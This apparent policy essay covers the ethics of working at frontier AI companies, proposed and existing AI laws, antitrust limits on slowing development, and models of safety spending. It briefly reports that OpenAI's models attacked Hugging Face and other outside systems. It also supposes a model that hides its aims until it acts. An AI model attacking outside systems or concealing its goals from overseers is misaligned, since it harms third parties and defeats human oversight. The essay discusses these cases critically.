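|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Direct: makes the next model more powerful | Mixed: may lower the risk but also makes models easier to sell | Indirect: brings in money for the next model |
| How essential | High for the few who find new methods, lower for the rest | Low for building the model, perhaps high for making it safe | Low, because many people can sell software |
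| Knowledge of the danger | Usually high | Very high | Varies, though Anthropic's prospectus now describes it |
| Shared purpose | Wants more powerful AI but not a catastrophe | Wants safe AI, and may also want the company to win | Wants sales |

The responsibility of safety researchers is the hardest to judge. Researchers worried about alignment helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The technique made models better behaved, but also made ChatGPT useful enough to start an AI boom.

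The account also implies that, if the project is wrong, worried employees who understand the danger and continue are more to blame than colleagues who have never thought about it, unless those colleagues have avoided thinking about it. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

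Shared purpose can matter to employees' responsibility even though nobody at these companies wants a catastrophe. If the wrong is exposing people to the risk without their agreement, a researcher who wants the company to build superintelligence first shares in the purpose. The leaders of such a project may be committing the wrong themselves rather than acting as accomplices.

Complicity can still be the best choice available. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, its perpetrators controlled refugee camps in Zaire and stole aid to rebuild their forces. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew that November, while other sections stayed for months to treat the sick. Those who stayed helped murderers, but they also saved people who had done nothing wrong. An AI employee who defends their work on the same grounds needs to be able to say who is better off because of it.

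### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later co-wrote Claude's constitution, tried to give such an answer when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Frontier developers can do some good things that outsiders can't easily do, such as studying the newest models and publishing evidence of danger. Anthropic is unusually likely to do them.
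2. This good outweighs the harm Anthropic does by speeding up the race.
3. Even if it doesn't, a particular job at Anthropic can do good.
4. Helping to design Claude's character is probably such a job, and it suits his skills.

He concedes far more to the critics than most defenders of the industry do. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that others might build it anyway, and he supports a well-designed global prohibition until people know much more about safety.

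The second step is the weakest. Carlsmith is less sure of it than he would like, and he distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic doing good at great cost to its business. But some of the most valuable things a developer could do, such as stopping at the right time, would be extremely expensive. If those are excluded, the argument has to rest on cheaper ones, such as publishing research.

His third step is better, because it separates the company's conduct from the employee's. He accepts that people who join a harmful institution should normally expect to strengthen whatever it is already doing. His evidence for exceptions is mainly his strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, are right to work where they do. That makes the argument hard to check for readers who don't know them.

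Carlsmith also grants that his own job, improving the instructions given to AI systems, may not help much, because most of the danger from misalignment may come from systems that disobey their instructions. He accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and make them reluctant to criticize the company.

Before joining, he secured the company's agreement that he could write about AI without its approval, except when writing about his own work there. If he found he couldn't write as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. This condition is useful because an employee can tell fairly easily whether it still holds. It is much harder to notice one's opinions drifting towards those of one's colleagues, another danger he acknowledges.

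Commenters asked when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race, and one quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who works there. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would not want to help build an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he said, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act or just make them laugh.

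### Coxon's reasons for leaving

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He resigned on September 8, 2026, at age 27, though no single discovery prompted him to leave. In an interview with TIME, reprinted by The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that AI developments were "speeding up" and "not under control".

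In his resignation post, quoted in CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. He called entering the final stage of that race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He argued that trying to solve alignment at such speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

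Coxon reverses the burden of proof in the usual argument for joining an AI company. He asks whether anyone has shown that the race is the best available course, whereas Carlsmith asks whether the world is better with Anthropic than without it. Coxon thinks agreements between American companies have become more realistic since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he expected that pressure to race would eventually make people "cut corners". His resignation is therefore a warning about where the company is heading rather than a report of wrongdoing.

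Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon failed to say what anyone should do about the danger. This is a little unfair, since Coxon wants leading companies at least to agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement, and he suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But he said little about how to get other countries to join.

Carlsmith and Coxon agree about most of the facts, and their different jobs explain much of their disagreement. Coxon's work made models more capable, so when he stopped, he was no longer contributing directly to what he feared. He told TIME that he "definitely" regretted the work, though he thought the danger was easier to see in hindsight. Carlsmith could reasonably stay in his job while advising someone in Coxon's to quit.

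### Whether staying gives influence

Many of Coxon's colleagues shared his fears. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him but stayed. Coxon described an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it safe. Staying is easier to justify if employees can also change what the company does.

Employees have sometimes changed what their companies do by objecting. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed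 the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and let people keep their shares. Saunders and his colleagues also won a promise by objecting internally to the release of OpenAI's most dangerous category of system.

None of these victories required a company to give up its place at the frontier. The most powerful action by AI staff so far was OpenAI employees' 2023 threat to leave, which they used to bring back Altman.

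Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter in 2026 urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter's effect is uncertain. Pressure from staff may help explain why OpenAI's deal with the Department of War included, by Altman's account, the limits Anthropic had insisted on, but OpenAI also had to consider its customers.

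The July 2026 letter asking the US government for help with pacing was broader. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from large companies and from startups such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By September it had more than 1,300.

Amodei signed the employees' open letter too, so it wasn't a revolt. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The letter is good evidence that worry is common inside the companies, but weaker evidence that employees can restrain their employers, because its signatories asked the government to act and committed themselves to nothing.

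Nolan attributes pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the concern behind the letter. The companies were also investigating their models' attacks on outside systems, which would have been reason enough to pause. On August 28, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have hurried him, but Anthropic had made a similar call in early June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei wrote that he had come over several months to favour "even more prudence".

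An employee acting alone has little power because the company can hire someone else. A conditional pledge might work better. For example, researchers could promise to stop work on a training run that broke an agreed safety rule, but only if a third of their colleagues had made the same promise. Nobody would have to give up a job in a protest too small to have an effect, and managers would know in advance how many researchers would stop work if the rule were broken. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they could organize on this scale within days.

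### Whether to stigmatise AI workers

Some people who want AI development to stop think that working for a frontier developer should be considered shameful, as many people consider working for a tobacco company. If fewer people were willing to do it, research would slow and wages would rise. Employees would also find it harder to treat the job as an ordinary career.

The usual objection to stigmatizing work at AI companies is that stigma has the most effect on people with a conscience. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 30 of whom worry about catastrophe, and the stigma leads 15 of the worried ones and five of the others to quit. If the company can't replace them, progress slows. If it replaces all 20 with people who don't care about the stigma, progress continues and the number of worried researchers falls from 30 to 15.

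Frontier developers can probably afford to replace workers deterred by stigma. In a 1990s survey, the economist Robert Frank asked Cornell students how much more they would need to be paid to write advertisements for Camel cigarettes than for the American Cancer Society. The average was about $24,000 a year. Even doubled for inflation, that is less than a tenth of the roughly $550,000 that a commenter on Carlsmith's post said Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers. Exceptional researchers are harder to replace, so stigma would matter more if it deterred them.

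The harm from losing careful employees depends on what they were achieving. It would be better for them to leave if they only made a dangerous project look responsible, but driving them out could be disastrous if they were finding faults that nobody else would look for. The record suggests that they can get companies to adopt better practices but have not yet stopped one from racing.

Stigmatizing all employees also discourages honesty. Hubinger and Marks told the public how dangerous they think their industry is. If people then treat them as worse than colleagues who deny the danger, others will learn to keep quiet. It makes more sense to criticize particular work, such as automating capabilities research without adequate safeguards, and to welcome employees who speak openly. Such criticism could still be unfair to some employees, because outsiders often can't tell what a particular researcher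 works on.

### Pay and shares

Employees may misjudge their own case because they have so much money at stake. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain by raising its valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but a slowdown could reduce their value. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

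Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now. He admitted they could bias his decisions, and that he wanted the money for his family and his freedom as well as for charity. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. One commenter objected that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't.

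An Anthropic employee replied that the shares hardly affected their thinking, and that friends, status and the wish to belong influenced it more. That may be true, but another commenter pointed out that people are poor judges of their own biases. Zarkesh recognized the extent of his own only after leaving. Social pressures also add to the financial problem, so they are no reason to ignore it.

As with the founders' pledges, giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict. According to another commenter on Carlsmith's post, Anthropic gives charities three dollars for every dollar of shares that relatively early employees donate, on up to half of their holdings. If an employee with $10 million in shares pledged half, and the company made its three-to-one match in shares, charities would get $20 million. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost the employee $500,000 and the charities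 $2 million.

A simpler remedy is to pay employees who judge safety with cash instead of equity. Carlsmith discusses this option and warns against paying them less overall, because good researchers might then choose capabilities work instead. Cash of equal value would avoid that problem. But they would still have a large salary to lose, so they would also need savings or another job offer before they could comfortably tell their employer to stop.

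## What each position implies for regulation

Employees who fear that their companies are moving too fast have mostly asked the government to act. What the government should do depends partly on which moral argument about frontier AI is right, but a moral argument supports a particular rule only when combined with a claim about the rule's effects.

| Moral premise | Rule it favours | Claim it also needs |
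|---|---|---|
| Delay kills people | Light rules | Stricter rules would cost more lives than they saved |
| Building is acceptable because rivals would build anyway | Limits that bind every developer | The limits would reach the rivals that matter |
| Nobody may impose this risk on people who haven't agreed to it | A ban or treaty | Other countries would comply, or a country should stop even if they don't |
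| Concentrated power is the worst danger | Open competition, without licences that favour established companies | Many lightly supervised developers are safer than a few closely supervised ones |

The first claim depends on the rule, though accelerationists often treat it as obvious. If a mandatory four-week test delayed an AI that would end all deaths, about 4.8 million people would die in those weeks. By the earlier arithmetic, the test would still save lives on average if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.06 percentage points. Medical regulation probably causes longer delays. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through American or European approval, and suggests that regulators accept some computer simulations in place of slow experiments. Cutting one year from that process would offset the delay from a dozen four-week tests.

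A company that justifies building frontier AI by its rivals' conduct should welcome a rule that stops those rivals too. It can still object that a particular rule is badly designed or leaves out foreign developers, but then it should say which rule it would accept. Amodei, for example, bases his case for legislation on what other companies might do. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he thinks nobody should rely on self-regulation because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

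People who think the risk is impermissible can support weaker measures as steps toward a ban. Those who fear concentrated power can also support some regulation, since limits on only the largest developers would restrain the companies they fear most.

### Amodei's five principles and OpenAI's two

Amodei published his principles for legislation on November 30, 2026:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
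2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators roughly employee-like access.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

OpenAI published its own proposals hours later. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) sums them up as two principles. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

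| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The start of training or internal use; later, capability thresholds | Capability thresholds, the first depending on whether people can still monitor what models do |
| Testing | Mandatory tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks | Developers demonstrate their safeguards; no tester named |
| Who decides | A government agency | Developers agree on shared limits, and society decides how far AI should exceed people; no enforcer named |
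| Limit on speed | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next | No waiting period, but a halt at each threshold until safeguards are good enough |
| Limit on capability | No fixed ceiling | A ceiling relative to people, which can rise |

The software developer Reece (2026) observes in *Today's AI safety posts* that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances and OpenAI with how much smarter than people it gets. The difference matters if alignment turns out to be very hard. If there are six more generations of Claude, as Häggström assumes, waits of 60 to 90 days for each would add up to 12 to 18 months. That is far more than Anthropic's voluntary 14 days would give, but the sixth model would still arrive whether or not anyone could control it, unless the government used its power to block it. OpenAI's ceiling would stay in place until safety improved,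 however long that took.

OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. The education writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is harsh, since the proposal was meant as a starting point, but a developer could endorse it today without changing its practices.

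Amodei's plan has a much stronger enforcer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if it posed no imminent danger. In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. However, thresholds depend on tests that can detect dangerous abilities, whereas an inspector can count chips without understanding the model.

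### Measuring capability by perplexity

OpenAI needs a measure of capability that every company can use. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Log-perplexity is a model's average error per token (a word or piece of a word) in predicting a text. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a method to replace reading models' written reasoning.

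Davidmanheim objects that the figures aren't comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. Suppose two models each have a total error of 91 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their errors per token are 0.70 and 0.51. A limit of 0.6 would stop only the second model, although both predict the passage equally well.

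Developers could make prediction error comparable across models by dividing it by the number of characters and using the same secret test passages. Training a model to carry out long tasks would be harder to account for, because it can make the model more dangerous without making it better at predicting text. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover that added risk.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

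Google DeepMind and xAI have published less detailed proposals. Parekh notes in the first part of his analysis that Hassabis and Musk, like Altman, endorsed Amodei's September call for pacing within hours of his making it, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. Endorsing pacing in general doesn't commit a company to any particular limit.

Their records on actual laws are mixed. Hassabis has argued for international bodies modelled on CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But Google opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans and made developers liable for some catastrophes. In 2025, Google also asked the White House for a federal law overriding state rules on frontier models. Musk supported SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. In 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Google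 signed all of it and Meta refused to sign. xAI also sued California over a law requiring developers to describe their training data.

Google's preference for international bodies fits the argument that rivals would build AI anyway. Its opposition to state rules fits less well, unless Google supports a federal rule at least as strict. Musk's support for SB 1047 was consistent with his years of warnings that AI could destroy humanity, although his company xAI has been among the weakest in safety ratings.

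### What developers must do now

| | Who it covers | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers training models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations; most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
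| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models against theft | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed September 2026 | Six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | Four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by the board | None |

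SB 53 mainly makes developers tell the public what they are doing. It gives California no power to block a model, and the maximum fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The EU's maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion, and the European Commission gained the power to impose such fines in August 2026. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but it can't easily stop an American company from using a dangerous model internally.

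The accord is weaker still. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, and *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) describes it as morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says its terms amounted to "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord could still matter if the government made it law, which the White House was considering, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

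Anthropic supported transparency laws in New York and Illinois as well as California. Since 2023, China has required many public AI services to undergo a security assessment and register, with an emphasis on the content the models produce. None of the rules in the table limits how fast capabilities advance.

A new California bill, SB 27, would limit frontier AI research by very large developers in two ways from April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It would cap the share of their computing power they could use for that research. It would also bar them from using a model to automate frontier research for a set period after the model last changed, though they could still sell, evaluate or further train it, or use it for safety and security. The bill would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year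 and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, hope the bill would buy time for a more lasting slowdown. In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they also argue that American limits would slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy. If so, a rule in one state could slow some of the rivals that developers cite as their reason for building.

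### Anthropic's leaked bill

If Anthropic builds frontier AI because less careful companies otherwise would, it should want a regulator that can stop those companies. Its draft federal bill, which leaked in October, is a good test of whether the company asks for the rules that its moral argument requires.

The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic's draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would have needed no licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Calvin thought some of the wording was meant to stop states from blocking dangerous uses of AI. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, another AI bill, and weaker in others. He didn't think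 it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

The most serious of these faults is the requirement that the risk be imminent. Someone can see a crack in an aircraft's wing before takeoff, but a model that hides its aims might give no clear sign of danger until it acted. A company could also train a dangerous model over several months without catastrophe being imminent on any single day.

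The draft was weaker than Amodei's own June essay, in which he compared AI regulation to aircraft inspection. He proposed that the government either test models itself or authorize and inspect the testers, and that it be able to block models with unacceptable risks, whether or not those risks were imminent.

Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei's November principles answer all three complaints. Under them, the government would license outside testers and could block a model without showing that catastrophe was near. Amodei says that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He adds that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

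In December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language and that his team had gone beyond what he intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). A legislator could have introduced the text as it stood, but Amodei had not read it. This makes it less likely that he was secretly working against his own public position, but it reflects poorly on the company's control over what it asks Congress to do.

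The draft failed the test, and the November principles mostly pass it. The next legislative text that Anthropic supports will be a better test, particularly if a version with a weaker regulator is more likely to become law.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who designed the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. He made the same charge against Amodei's November 2026 plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). LeCun has argued that companies use frightening studies to get governments to regulate freely downloadable models out of existence.

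In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander replies that independent experts are just as worried as company leaders, and that the leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei was debating how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped companies could be made to cooperate on safety. Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, took up the same cause without working for a large AI company. Alexander also thinks inventing the danger would be a very stupid way to make money.

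This is convincing evidence that Amodei believes what he says. It doesn't show that the rules he proposes are fair to competitors, because a company can sincerely support rules that also benefit it. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern after the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction and the bootleggers who supported them for profit.

Well-meant rules sometimes help large companies. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Fixed compliance costs hurt small companies most. If testing cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue but 20% of the revenue of a startup that earned $100 million.

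Sacks's most specific complaint concerns this problem. The leaked bill defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point, because if Nvidia's H100 chips cost $2 an hour to rent and ran at 40% of their top speed, such a training run would cost roughly $14 million, which many startups could afford. As chips get cheaper, more companies would exceed the threshold every year.

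But this is a reason to raise the threshold rather than to have no rule. SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher and exempts companies with less revenue from most of its duties. SB 27 applies only to companies that spend $1 billion a year on frontier research, and Amodei's November principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Some of Amodei's proposals would burden Anthropic more than its competitors. A wait before using a much stronger model for research would most restrict whoever has the strongest model, and would give competitors time to catch up. Mandatory tests could favour established companies, depending on the threshold. Of his proposals, tighter export controls most clearly help American developers commercially, because they keep chips from Chinese rivals. Judging each rule by whom it would burden is more useful than arguing about whether its author is sincere.

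### Money in elections

Advocates of lighter regulation have put much more money into politics than advocates of stricter rules. Leading the Future, the $125 million group backed by Andreessen's firm and Brockman, first targeted Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a group supporting Trump.

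On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in total. Even $75 million would have been less than half of what Leading the Future and Meta's campaign had together.

Anthropic's donation matches its stated view that developers need binding rules, though critics could call it an investment in rules that suit the company. Brockman's position is harder to follow because he signed OpenAI's November call for limits on superintelligence but has paid for campaigns against people who pass strict state laws. These actions are compatible if he wants a single national rule and objects only to fifty different state ones. He would be more convincing if he spent similar amounts on getting the national rule passed.

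The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton that voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI", and expected Democrats to regulate it more actively. But a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's principles have also been poorly received outside Anthropic. For the next two years, strict rules are therefore more likely to come from the states, so it matters a great deal whether federal law overrides them.

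### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

If all developers think a slower race would be safer, they could in principle agree to slow down without waiting for Congress, but competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal without asking whether they do any good. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

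Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978, a professional society told the Supreme Court that it stopped engineers from competing on price because cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that the society couldn't defend the agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay their models because racing was dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

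Antitrust law has good reasons to be suspicious when competitors cooperate on safety, because they can also cooperate to avoid paying for it. In 1969, the US government accused the major American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce pollution. The carmakers settled the case and promised not to make such agreements. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement on cleaning diesel exhaust.

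Some options carry much less risk under competition law. Each company can slow down by itself, as OpenAI did when it paused work on its most capable models in September. Companies can also publish safety research and agree on testing methods. Courts normally assess such cooperation by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. Companies can also lobby together for a law that binds them all, because the Supreme Court has largely protected joint petitions to the government from competition law since 1961.

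In September, Altman said that OpenAI could begin giving the public more confidence in its safety without legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He mentioned independent auditors and safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe. He was right about those measures, but a promise by several competitors not to build models above a certain capability is much closer to an agreement to limit output.

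Kyle Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, notes that Congress had already written the exemption the companies wanted, but that House leaders scheduled a vote on electricity costs instead. Sacks told Amodei to "go ahead" and said the companies should stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. His encouragement would give them little protection, because he can't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and a later administration could take a different view.

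An antitrust exemption should cover only agreements about dangerous capabilities, so that companies still compete on price and ordinary products. A public body should also approve each agreement, to guard against the cartel that accelerationists fear. Amodei's plan mostly avoids the antitrust problem because the government would set the limits. OpenAI's common limits are more exposed to a lawsuit as long as developers set them for one another, so OpenAI has a practical reason to name a public authority that would adopt them.

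## What developers owe to safety

Until a law or an agreement limits every frontier developer, each one decides how much to spend on safety. A company that claims its presence makes AI safer has to spend enough to outweigh the danger it adds, even if it already spends more than its rivals.

### What society should spend

Jones, whose model weighed growth against extinction, has also estimated how much a country should spend to reduce the danger. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses American policymakers' value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could be justified. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to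 address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

The best amount depends on how much each extra dollar lowers the risk. If *x* is spending per person, δ(*x*) is the risk that remains and *V* is the dollar value of a life, a country should keep spending until

−δ′(*x*) × *V* = 1

which means that the last dollar per person buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety. With *V* at $10 million, a dollar per person is worth spending if it lowers the risk by more than one in ten million. One percent of American GDP, roughly $900 per person, would have to lower it by only 0.009 percentage points.

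Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. His central case calls for about four times what the US government spends on defence, according to the newsletter post *preventing the terminator scenario*. If the risk is half as large, the best amount falls to 8.3% of GDP. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, it is 5.9%. If people also value their children's and grandchildren's lives, it is 29.5%. If spending did not reduce the risk at all, the best amount would be zero, however large the risk.

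Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. They prefer this analysis to arguments from the distant future, which would also justify extreme sacrifices that voters wouldn't accept.

Who should pay is a separate question. Whoever creates a danger normally has the first duty to reduce it, but 1% of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, five times Anthropic's total costs at the third-quarter rate. Developers couldn't pay that much from their current revenue, so governments would have to pay most of it or reduce the danger in another way, such as by slowing development.

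### How much one company would need to spend

Under the starting figures in the earlier example, a careful company that joins the race does more good than harm only if its own risk is below 16.7%, compared with 20% for its rivals.

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* makes it possible to estimate what that would take. In Gan's model, a developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Half of what it learns about safety needs no dedicated computing, because it comes from sources such as studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so if *s* is the share of computing spent on safety, the speed of learning relative to the start is

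½ + ½√(*s* / 5%)

Doubling the safety share therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. At the starting share, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Nobody has measured this figure. Gan chose it to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project that careful regulation could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and he treats that cut as the effect of a year's pause.

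Suppose the careful company's rivals stay at 5%, and it takes the extra computing from its customers so that its models arrive no later. Gan's formulas then give these break-even shares:

| How well safety research works, compared with Gan's figure | Share of computing the company must spend on safety |
|---|---|
| Equally well | 8.5% |
| Half as well | 13% |
| A quarter as well | 24% |
| A tenth as well | 81%, which is impossible while capability research takes 50% |

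The company's other figures are invented, so 8.5% isn't a target for any real developer. But the table shows why a safety budget somewhat larger than a rival's may not be enough. If safety research isn't very effective, a company can't justify joining the race by doing more of it.

Gan asks whether extra safety computing should come from customers or from capability research. He first supposes that customers can give up 11.5% of the services they would have received while AI advances from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts. That frees enough computing to keep safety's share at a constant 14.8%, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using the same budget early works better, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. A developer that puts more than a third of its computing into safety at first, and returns to 5%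 by the halfway point, cuts the risk to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

Taking computing from capability research delays better models, but it also gives researchers more time. In Gan's model, it is the better source if research takes more than 64% of a developer's computing. By his reading of Anthropic's prospectus, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026, so he concludes that Anthropic should take the computing for extra safety work from capability research. This is uncertain because the rest of the spending covers free users and the company's internal use as well as research, and because the answer also depends on how much customers value additional services.

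Gan's results assume that the danger ends once AI surpasses human experts, perhaps because such AI helps align its successors. In a version where the danger continues, the constant rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The modest budget is therefore useful only if something else makes the finished systems safe.

### Whether a developer can promise safety by a deadline

Governments might want developers to promise both to keep the danger below a limit and not to let safety work delay AI so long that a rival overtakes them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out when developers could keep both promises. It caps the combined danger from three companies at about 4.9% a month and lets no capability arrive more than a year late.

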